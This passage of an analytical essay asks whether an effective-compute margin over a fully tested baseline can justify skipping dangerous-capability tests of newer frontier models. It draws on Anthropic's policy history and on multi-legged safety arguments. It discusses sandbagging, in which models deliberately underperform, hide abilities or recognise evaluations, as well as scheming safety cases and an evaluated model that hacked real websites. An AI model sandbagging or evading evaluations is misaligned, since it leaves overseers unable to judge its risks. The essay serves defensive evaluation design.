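Later models within the margin skip full testing because the baseline passed, so if the developer cleared the baseline by mistake, it has no sound basis for clearing them either. Measuring effective compute more carefully would not help, because it shows how far apart two models are and not whether either is dangerous.

### How one error spreads

Suppose a developer believes that its baseline, A, is 6x below the CBRN-3 threshold, but its testers left out a technique that improves results on weapons work as much as 3x more training compute would. With that technique, A is only 2x below the threshold. The developer releases three models with 1.5x, 2.5x and 3.8x A's effective compute, all without full tests because they fall within a 4x margin. When people use the technique on them, the first is still below the threshold and the other two are past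 it.

In general, a gain of $u$ that the testers missed divides the buffer. The new model is below the threshold only if

$$K \times e \times p < \frac{B}{u}$$

where $K$ is the measured multiple, $e$ the measurement error, $p$ the gain from later improvements and $B$ the buffer the developer thought it had. If $u$ is larger than $B$, the baseline itself is past the threshold, and so is every model ahead of it.

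A developer's confidence that a model is below the threshold also cannot be higher for a model ahead of the baseline than for the baseline itself. If there is a 5 percent chance that the baseline, A, is past the threshold, the chance for a more capable model is at least 5 percent, however small the step between them.

A full test of the new model could catch the mistake, but if testers leave out the same technique they left out when testing the baseline, they will probably clear the new model too.

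### Ways to clear a dangerous model

Weak elicitation is the most familiar reason that tests underestimate a model's capabilities. Anthropic acknowledged in its first policy that nobody could yet determine the true upper limit of what a generative model can do. A test's token budget can determine the result, as it did for some of AISI's hacking tasks.

Results also depend on which version of a model is tested. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, Anthropic tested several snapshots from training, including some without safety training. Some did better on weapons questions and others on hacking or autonomous work, so the company recorded the highest score any snapshot reached. Testing only the release version would have underestimated the model in some fields.

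Good elicitation does not help if the developer has no test for the relevant threat. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to make a compelling case that it had mapped the most likely and consequential threats and had left no substantial one untested. That case is hard to make for CBRN-4, the threshold for helping state weapons programmes. In its report on Opus 4.5, Anthropic said it had a limited understanding of who the actors were, which capabilities mattered and how those would translate into real-world risk, partly because much of the information is restricted. If the baseline's tests miss a threat, measuring the effective compute of later models will not reveal it either.

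Testers can also misunderstand the conditions of their own tests. The blogger thezvi recounts in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a model in one of Anthropic's evaluations had unintended open access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only during a large review after events at OpenAI. Internet access would tend to raise scores, so this fault probably did not make a dangerous model seem safe, but a fault that lowered scores could have gone unnoticed for just as long.

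A capable model might also fail tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2023 Anthropic expected that a misaligned model two safety levels above Claude 2 might be aware enough to hide its abilities from some tests. In an August 2026 risk report, the company argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities, because in tests they were bad at reasoning without writing it down and at hiding what they were doing. thezvi thinks this is probably true for now, but objects that the evidence comes from evaluations, which a model with such abilities might recognise. thezvi also says that Anthropic worries it is wrong about this, and accepts that many of its other conclusions would then fail.

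thezvi expects testers to catch conscious sandbagging over time. A model that simply does not try very hard would be more difficult to detect, and thezvi thinks that this already happens to some extent. In either case the margin could be accurate and the clearance still wrong, because a model can hold back on a weapons test without its pretraining loss having been any higher.

Anthropic has also used continuity with past models as evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 was not deceiving its testers. This resembles a margin argument, but it concerns honesty rather than capability. The argument is reasonable if the earlier models were too weak to deceive anyone, but if one of them had already deceived its testers, continuity would be a reason to suspect the new model as well.

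### The October 2024 compliance review

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed its policy in the first year. In one domain, it had not explicitly designed its tests to establish the policy's 6x buffer. It could not confidently predict a buffer with its techniques, so it had relied on empirical observations and rough forecasts. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques. The company had also replaced the policy's placeholder tasks for testing autonomy but had not updated the policy. It thought that the new tasks were a stronger test and that the old wording was ambiguous about whether an update was necessary.

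Anthropic judged that all of this posed minimal risk. For the buffer, its reason was that capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, though it added that quantitative predictions might become necessary in future. It also believed there was little risk that its elicitation had led it to substantially underestimate its models. Its internal report had disclosed the gaps, and Anthropic had begun to track them systematically.

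The conclusion was probably right for the models of 2024, which seem to have been some way below the threshold. But smooth improvement is little reassurance unless the developer knows how far away the threshold is and how quickly the model is approaching it, and Anthropic had just said that it could not predict the distance with confidence. Seven months later, Anthropic could no longer rule out CBRN-3 for its newest model.

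The 6x buffer had justified the 4x interval, but Anthropic dropped the buffer in the same revision that made 4x a reason to skip testing. After that, the policy contained no figure that readers could use to judge whether 4x was small enough.

### Comparing with the last model tested in full

Even a correct clearance covers only a limited range of later models. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy therefore compared each new model with "the last model that underwent a comprehensive assessment". Comparing it with the last release would not work, because that release may not have had a comprehensive assessment itself.

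Suppose a developer has a 4x margin, and each of its releases has 3x the effective compute of the one before.

| Release | Total increase since the original baseline | Compared with the last model tested in full | Compared with the last release |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3x | 3x: exempt | 3x: exempt |
| Second | 9x | 9x: full test | 3x: exempt |
| Third | 27x | 3x above the second release: exempt | 3x: exempt |

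The correct comparison, with the last fully tested model, triggers a full test at the second release, which becomes the new baseline if it passes. If each release is instead compared with the one before it, no release triggers a test, and the third has 27 times the effective compute of the only fully tested model, even though each step was within the margin.

A time limit can fail in the same way. If effective compute grows 15x a year, a 3x step takes about five months. If a model were released at each step, and each release restarted a six-month time limit, the limit would never expire. By the third release, the last full test would be more than 14 months old.

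The developer should measure each new model's effective compute directly against the tested baseline, because errors can build up if it multiplies together the estimated increases between successive models. Three estimates that are each too low by a factor of 1.2 would understate the total increase by a factor of about 1.7.

A model that has been only lightly tested should not become the new baseline. Anthropic's voluntary tests of Claude Opus 4.1 were not a comprehensive assessment, so Opus 4 remained the model to compare with. The current policy, version 3.4, is worded more loosely. Under it, Anthropic must publish a new analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than all those whose relevant risks it has already analysed publicly, for example in a system card. If one of those analyses was mainly a comparison with an earlier model, the next model could be compared with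 a model that had itself relied on a comparison. Anthropic could prevent this by counting only analyses based on direct tests.

### Baselines without a clearance

In the cases so far, the baseline model had been cleared of dangerous capabilities, rightly or wrongly. Since May 2025, Anthropic's best models have not been cleared of CBRN-3 capabilities. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that month, it said it had not yet determined whether the model needed ASL-3 protections, and applied them as a precaution. It had decided that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need these protections, but acknowledged a "very real possibility" that its next models would.

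Opus 4 then did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on key tests, so Anthropic could not rule out the need for ASL-3. This did not mean Anthropic had shown the model to be dangerous. In a footnote to version 2.2 of its policy, it had anticipated a long period in which models would not be demonstrably close to a threshold but it still could not rule out the risk to its own satisfaction.

A developer cannot use an unresolved baseline like this to show that another model is below the threshold. For example, a model with half of Opus 4's effective compute would be 1.5x past CBRN-3 if Opus 4 is 3x past it, but 2x below the threshold if Opus 4 is just short. The measurement is the same in both cases, so the developer cannot tell from it which is true.

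The comparison can still show that the smaller model is no more dangerous than Opus 4. If so, ASL-3 protections that are good enough for Opus 4 should be good enough for the smaller model. This argument relies on safeguards, so it is a control argument rather than an inability argument. It also needs a stricter comparison, because a model with 3x the effective compute of Opus 4 is within a 4x margin but could be more dangerous. Anthropic made this stricter kind of comparison in July 2026, when it judged Claude Opus 5 no riskier than Claude Mythos 5 on chemical and biological weapons and gave Opus 5 the existing ASL-3 protections.

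The argument also requires that the protections work as well on the new model as on the old one, and that they be switched on. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August 2026 risk report disclosed that Anthropic had handled contractors' exchanges without these filters for eleven months. A model whose safety case relies on a safeguarded baseline has no protection of its own during such a gap.

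Knowing that a model is no more capable than its baseline is also not enough to assess every kind of risk. In June 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 did not advance the capability frontier set by Anthropic's larger models, but still tested it. Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned behaviour as very low but higher than for previous Sonnet models.

Evaluations can clear a baseline model for one threshold but not another. When Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4, it also ruled out the need for the next level of protection. A margin measured from Opus 4 could therefore be evidence that a newer model is below the CBRN-4 threshold, but not that it is below CBRN-3. Developers need a cleared baseline for each threshold, though the same model often serves for several.

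### Clearances that rest on judgement

The higher thresholds have since become difficult to rule out too. Claude Opus 4.5 roughly reached the benchmark cutoffs that Anthropic had set in advance for ruling out AI R&D-4, its threshold for fully automating an entry-level researcher's job. Anthropic therefore surveyed 18 employees who used the model heavily, and none thought it could do the whole job. The company expected Opus 4.5 to lack the coherence and judgement for several weeks of independent work, but thought it plausible that models with very effective scaffolding were not far from the threshold.

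It also found the CBRN-4 decision less clear than it would have liked. In a trial with experts, those using Opus 4.5 scored substantially higher and made fewer critical errors than those using earlier models, but they still made critical errors that left them without a workable protocol.

Anthropic again concluded in February 2026 that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed AI R&D-4. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that most of the autonomy tests had become saturated, meaning that models did too well on them for the tests to tell the models apart. The conclusion therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's risk report did not adequately support the conclusion, but agreed with the conclusion based on later evidence.

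Crossing the AI R&D-4 threshold would have required Anthropic to argue that the model was sufficiently aligned or monitored. When it released Opus 4.5, Anthropic promised to write such an argument for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so that it would comply with its policy without deciding difficult cases near the threshold. This is a sensible way to handle an unresolved baseline, because those models get extra scrutiny even if Anthropic misjudges whether they crossed the threshold.

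Later in February, version 3.0 of the policy replaced AI R&D-4 with a much higher threshold. In the current version, Anthropic counts the threshold as met if its models could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI research has dramatically accelerated AI progress. A model said in mid-2026 not to cross the AI research threshold may therefore have crossed the old one, and the clearances from Opus 4.5 to the present don't all refer to the same threshold.

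Even against the new bar, Anthropic was less confident in its August risk report on Model 2, which it uses only internally, than in earlier reports. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the report's explanation that the company's most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Axios also reports a similar problem at OpenAI, which was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking capabilities.

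Model 2's scores also show that a general capability measure may be a poor guide to how close a model is to a threshold. According to thezvi, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about a month of progress. But on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8 percent against 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. thezvi suspects that the index understates Model 2, which Anthropic may have built for internal work. A rule based on the index would have treated the difference between the models as minor, even though Model 2 did considerably better on a test much more relevant to the threshold.

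The picture for biological weapons is similar. In June 2026 Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 did not cross its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It believed that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The first such judgement Anthropic published after the August report was for Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic again expressed some uncertainty and kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5.

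These decisions may all be correct, and experts can consider evidence that a benchmark misses. But the decisions are a poor starting point for a margin because they don't measure how far the model is from a dangerous capability. If none of 18 employees thinks that a model could replace a junior researcher, the developer still does not know whether the next model can safely have 1.5x or 4x as much effective compute. A test with a numerical score at least gives the developer something to extrapolate, until models reach the top of the scale.

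### When a clearance should expire

A clearance records what testers could get a model to do at a particular time, and it can become wrong without any change to the model. In its first policy, Anthropic planned for the possibility that it had under-elicited a model already in use. If the model turned out to reach the warning level, the company would stop supplying it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. In an emergency, it would quickly add the minimum safeguards needed to continue serving existing customers, then do a detailed post-mortem and change the policy.

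Anthropic expected that it would rarely have to withdraw a model, because of the safety buffer. This is reasonable if the buffer exists, since a model could reach the warning level and still be up to 6x below the threshold. But the tests in one domain were not designed to establish that buffer, and models that Anthropic had exempted would have used up part of it. If model A reaches the warning level, a model with 3.8x its effective compute may be only 1.6x below the threshold.

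The provision covered only the under-elicited model. Under a margin rule, it should also cover every model that went untested because of a comparison with that one. The more capable of these models are the most urgent cases, because they have less room for error than the baseline had.

New elicitation methods are the clearest reason to reconsider a model's clearance. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy handled them with its six-month limit, which applied to existing models as well as new ones. Six months after its full test, the baseline model counted as notably more capable and needed another one, even if the company had released nothing since.

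A change in the threshold can also make an old clearance out of date, because a test designed for the old threshold does not necessarily show whether a model meets the new one. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons to track the threat it was most concerned about. thezvi thinks the new wording describes the main danger reasonably well, but worries that it covers only whether a model can replace scarce human experts and leaves out other routes to a weapon.

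Anthropic's regular risk reports now let it revise its conclusions without waiting for a new model. It did so in August 2026, when it raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations, not to a leap in its models' capabilities.

A fixed expiry date is easy to enforce, but a developer should not wait for it if new evidence arrives earlier, and it needs to know which models to reassess. Anthropic's (2025) report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 might sabotage work offers a useful precedent, because it sets conditions under which its argument also covers later models. Opus 4.1 met them, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not. A developer that kept a similar record of which models are covered for each threshold, with the baseline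 and date behind every exemption, could find all the affected models as soon as it discovered a fault in the original test.

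## How much the margin adds to other evidence

A developer can test a new model directly and also point out that it is only slightly ahead of a cleared baseline, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.1. If the tests find no dangerous capabilities and the margin is small, the two results together seem more convincing than either alone. How much more convincing depends on whether both could be wrong for the same reason.

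### Arguments with two legs

Safety engineers call an argument that combines several lines of evidence a multi-legged argument, with each line of evidence as a leg. The safety case for Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had two legs for the software in the reactor's protection system. One was evidence of how well engineers had developed the software, and the other was evidence from analysing and testing the finished product. The split between a compute margin and capability tests is similar, since the margin mostly concerns how the developer made the model and the tests concern what it can do.

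Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, tried to calculate how much a second line of argument adds to confidence in a claim. In one of their examples, a protection system handles 4,603 test demands without a failure. This gives 99 percent confidence that it fails less than once in a thousand demands, provided the test demands resemble real ones. If the engineers are only 99 percent sure of that assumption, their doubt about the claim roughly doubles, to 2 percent, and more tests of the same kind cannot remove the extra doubt.

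A second leg can remove some of it if its assumptions are different. Suppose a leg leaves 10 percent doubt even when its assumptions are true, and there is a 10 percent chance that they are false. One such leg gives 81 percent confidence. With two, Bloomfield and Littlewood's cautious estimate of the remaining doubt is

$$a(1-r) + r$$

where $a$ is the 10 percent doubt that a sound leg leaves and $r$ is the chance that both legs have false assumptions. If $r$ is 1 percent, as it would be if the assumptions failed independently, confidence rises to 89.1 percent. If $r$ is 5 percent, confidence is 85.5 percent. If the assumptions always fail together, $r$ is 10 percent and confidence stays at 81 percent, so the second leg adds nothing.

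Bloomfield and Littlewood doubted that the legs of a real argument would be independent, because engineers who find one assumption false learn that they understand the system less well than they thought. They also cited research showing that physicists were overconfident for more than a century about the accuracy of their estimates of physical constants such as the speed of light, even with a worldwide community working on the problem.

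*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) models a safety argument with two legs, one based on testing and the other on mathematical proof. The testing leg depends on a reliable way to tell whether each test run went right, and the proof leg depends on a correct specification of what the software should do. In one example, the test check and the specification each had an 80 percent chance of being correct, and errors in the two tended to occur together. After good results from both legs, the remaining doubt was 6.2 percent, compared with 7.4 percent from testing alone and 12 percent from proof alone. Multiplying the two single-leg figures, as if the legs were independent, would have given 0.9 percent.

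They also found a case in which two legs that each left 12 percent doubt left only 4.5 percent together. They describe the correlation in this case as positive, but the probabilities they list make it negative, which means that an error in one leg's assumptions made an error in the other's less likely. This would help a developer, but the margin and the tests have too much in common to combine this way.

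In Littlewood and Wright's model, good test results can even lower confidence in the software. In an extreme example, 17,921 test runs without a failure cut confidence from 99.6 to 66.8 percent, because such a clean record made it more likely that the testers' check was missing failures. Littlewood and Wright did not know whether real experts would ever hold beliefs that lead to this outcome. Still, if a capable AI model scores zero on every dangerous-capability test, that should raise a similar suspicion that the tests are missing capabilities.

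### What the margin and the tests share

A margin depends on the tests of the baseline model. The company that ran them normally tests the new model too, with many of the same staff, threat models and elicitation methods. The table shows how various flaws would affect each line of evidence.

| Flaw | Effect on the new model's tests | Effect on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Testers overlook a route to harm | They miss the danger | They missed it in the baseline too |
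| Testers leave out a strong elicitation technique | Scores are too low | The baseline is closer to the threshold than it seems |
| The token budget is too small | Scores are too low | The baseline is closer to the threshold than it seems |
| Software fails during the new model's tests | Scores may be too low | None |
| Only the new model underperforms on purpose | Scores are too low | None, if the estimate comes from training records |
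| New data add a skill in one dangerous field | None; good tests would find the skill | The estimate may hardly change |
| The efficiency factor is too low | None | The estimate is too low |

The first three flaws affect both the margin and the tests, and they include some of the most common reasons for wrongly judging a dangerous baseline model safe. The margin helps the tests only with the next two flaws, which are specific to the new model. For the last two, the tests protect against an error in the margin.

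A performance-based estimate of effective compute is even less independent of the tests, because it also depends on the new model's behaviour. If the model holds back on the benchmarks as well as the tests, both the estimate and the test results will make it look weaker than it is.

The two legs also carry unequal weight when they disagree. In Bloomfield and Littlewood's example of a proof that software has no faults, a single failure in testing refutes the proof. Similarly, if a new model succeeds at a dangerous task, a small margin is no reason to discount that result. The developer should instead ask whether the baseline could already do the task.

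A long list of direct tests can provide fewer separate pieces of evidence than it seems to. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that the model lacked either the stealth or the awareness of its own situation that scheming would require. It had eleven tests of situational awareness, but nine of them checked whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file to finish a task, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. They thought only two of the five stealth tests gave the argument meaningful support.

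The stealth and awareness results also shared a weakness, because a model could have produced both by deliberately underperforming. DeepMind acknowledged this possibility but did not rule it out. The reviewers objected that almost all the evidence came from behavioural tests, whereas safety cases in other industries also draw on design analysis, operating experience and checks on the development process. A margin based on benchmark scores would not have answered that objection, because benchmarks are behavioural tests too.

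### The arithmetic of a shared flaw

Suppose a new model has a dangerous capability, and the margin and the other evidence each have a 10 percent chance of missing it. If their errors are independent, both will miss it 1 percent of the time. A flaw they share would raise that chance.

Now suppose there is an 8 percent chance of a flaw that makes both legs miss the capability, such as an elicitation technique that nobody at the company knows about. Let $s$ be the chance of this flaw and $x$ the chance that a leg misses for its own reasons when the flaw is absent. Then

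$$P(\text{both miss}) = s + (1-s)\,x^2$$

Each leg still misses 10 percent of the time overall, so $x$ is about 2.2 percent. Both legs then miss together 8.04 percent of the time, almost always because of the shared flaw.

| Chance of a shared flaw | Chance that both legs miss |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 2% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 5.3% |
| 8% | 8.0% |
| 10% | 10% |

The difference affects the developer's final estimate of the risk. Suppose the developer initially thought there was a 20 percent chance that the new model had the capability, and that neither the tests nor the margin ever raises a false alarm. A clean test result alone lowers that probability to 2.4 percent. Adding an independent margin would lower it to 0.25 percent, but adding a margin with the 8 percent shared flaw lowers it only to 2.0 percent.

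A third line of evidence with the same flaw would still leave about an 8 percent chance of a miss. Making the flaw less likely helps more. If the developer halved its probability to 4 percent, for example by bringing in an outside team with different elicitation methods, the tests alone would miss 6.1 percent of the time, which is less often than both lines of evidence together would miss if the flaw's probability stayed the same.

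These figures are only illustrations, and the margin may miss more than 10 percent of dangerous models. But even if it missed 40 percent, the chance that both legs missed would rise only from 8.0 to 8.7 percent, because the shared flaw accounts for most of that chance.

### Training records as a check on low scores

The developer's training records are the most independent part of the margin because the model under test does not produce them. They show how many chips ran for how long, on what data and with which methods. Bloomfield and Littlewood describe safety arguments in which a deliberately simple second leg covers the weaknesses of a complex main leg, and training records could serve as the simple one.

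Suppose the baseline can do hacking tasks that take a person an hour, and the new model has 3x the baseline's effective compute, according to the records. If task length grows with compute at the rate Whitfill and colleagues found, the new model should manage tasks of about 100 minutes. If it manages only 15 minutes, the developer needs to find out why. The model may be holding back or refusing the tasks, or the testing software may be broken. The training run may also have gone badly, in which case the low score reflects the model's actual ability.

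Fine-tuning can help separate these explanations. If the score jumps after a little training on demonstrations, the model probably had most of the ability already. A score that stays low is less conclusive.

This check works even with a rough estimate. If the true multiple could be anywhere from 1.5x to 6x, the expected task length is between 72 and 135 minutes, and a result of 15 minutes is suspicious anywhere in that range. The same estimate could not clear the model under a 4x limit, because the true multiple might be higher. Training records are therefore better at warning of a hidden capability than at showing that a capability is absent. A warning needs only a large gap between the expected and actual scores, while showing absence requires an accurate estimate and a baseline that really was well below the threshold.

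The check can also miss a model that holds back only a little. If the new model matched the baseline's 60 minutes, its score would be just below the expected range, and the developer could easily attribute this to chance. This is a problem for a margin rule because the rule applies to models close to the baseline, and the smaller a model's expected gain, the less it has to hold back to match the baseline.

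The check fails completely if the baseline underperformed to the same degree. Suppose the baseline could do four-hour tasks but completed only one-hour tasks when tested, and the new model can do tasks of more than six and a half hours but completes only 100-minute tasks. The scores rise exactly as the records predict, although both models are performing far below their ability. A longer series of models would help if the earliest ones were too weak to underperform on purpose, because scores should drop below the trend when the behaviour begins. But if the behaviour developed gradually, the trend would only look a little flatter.

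The records are also less independent if AI systems help keep them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* warns of a circular dependence when AI systems contribute to the logging and evaluation software that later oversees AI. A developer that uses training records as a check should store them where its models cannot change them, and compare them with data from outside the training software, such as electricity use.

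### How published safety cases treat this evidence

Published work on inability arguments uses training compute as supporting evidence. *Safety Cases* uses forecasts from training compute to support only the claim that the model will stay incapable while it is in use. These forecasts do not replace tests of what the model can do now.

Goemans and colleagues use scaling trends more indirectly. Their template relies on fine-tuning to rule out deliberate underperformance, and they think a scheming model could resist fine-tuning only after a sudden, large jump in capability. Tracking how loss or task performance changes with model size or compute "may in turn offer some evidence" that no such jump has occurred. The trend thus supports the fine-tuning check, which supports the test result. They thought models in 2024 were very unlikely to be capable of this kind of deception, so their argument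 depended little on the trend.

Other authors allow for evidence that does not come from tests, but they mean something other than effective compute. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* notes that an inability argument could in theory rest on an understanding of the AI system. Effective compute provides little such understanding, since it summarises how much went into a model or how well it performs, not how it works. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists mechanism inspection, alignment evaluation and red-team testing as evidence for arguments about limited capability. *From Approximation to Emergence* accepts scaling analysis as one part of an evaluation but not a substitute for it, because average loss can improve smoothly while a model still fails in rare, safety-critical cases.

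A margin might be more useful for deciding how long a safety case lasts. In its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google assumed that if a model stayed below an alert threshold, models developed before the next regular tests would not reach the corresponding capability level. DeepMind expected its scheming argument to cover immediate successors for about four months. The external reviewers criticised this limit as informal and not tied to anything measurable, especially since DeepMind was working to improve planning and other skills that scheming also requires. An effective-compute limit would at least be measurable, though it would need a separate condition for post-training.

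A stricter approach is to end the claim whenever the model changes. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) presents a trial safety case for a fictional robotics company that uses Gemini 2.5 to write code. The case lasts three months, but moving to a new version such as Gemini 2.6 requires revalidation before the model can again add code to the company's products, with no exemption for a small increase in compute.

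Most of these safety cases treat each claim as true or false, so they have no good way to include weak evidence. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, point out that developers often cannot justify such definite claims, and Goemans and colleagues suggest attaching probabilities instead. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, offer a method for calculating confidence in an argument from how it breaks down into smaller claims. With probabilities, a developer could give the margin a small weight, but it would need the chance of a shared flaw, which is the hardest number to estimate.

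### What an assessor should ask to see

An assessor might be a regulator, an outside reviewer or a company's own safety board. Before giving the margin any weight, the assessor should ask for:

- **The baseline's test reports.** These should give the date, the threats covered, the elicitation methods, the token budgets and any steps against deliberate underperformance. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends disclosing much of this for the model under review, and a margin makes it just as important for the baseline.
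- **Both estimates of effective compute, with ranges.** The input-based estimate should come with the training records and the experiments behind the efficiency factor. If the top of either range is outside the margin, the developer has not shown that the model is inside it.
- **A list of what the two rounds of testing share.** It should cover staff, tasks, software and threat models. A second round by a different team with its own tasks deserves more weight than a larger round by the same people.
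- **A prediction from before the tests.** The developer should write down the scores it expects from the training records, and how low a score would trigger an investigation. Otherwise it can easily explain away a low score afterwards.
- **Every relevant change since the baseline.** This includes new data in the dangerous field, stronger models used as teachers, and all post-training.
- **The conditions that would end the claim,** such as a new elicitation technique or a discovery that the baseline's tests were faulty.

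The assessor should also ask someone outside the company to look for a single flaw that could undermine both the margin and the other evidence. *Safety Cases* recommends that third-party experts write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, which evaluators would read alongside the developer's safety case. The external review of DeepMind's argument took about four person-months, so a developer that relies on the margin to avoid a month of testing may save little work if it has to justify the margin properly.

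If the developer provides all of this and the outside experts find no serious shared flaw, the margin is modest evidence that nothing went wrong specifically with the new model's tests. If the baseline reports or the list of shared methods are missing, the assessor cannot tell whether the chance that both lines of evidence miss a dangerous capability is closer to 1 percent or 8 percent, and should judge the model on its direct tests alone.
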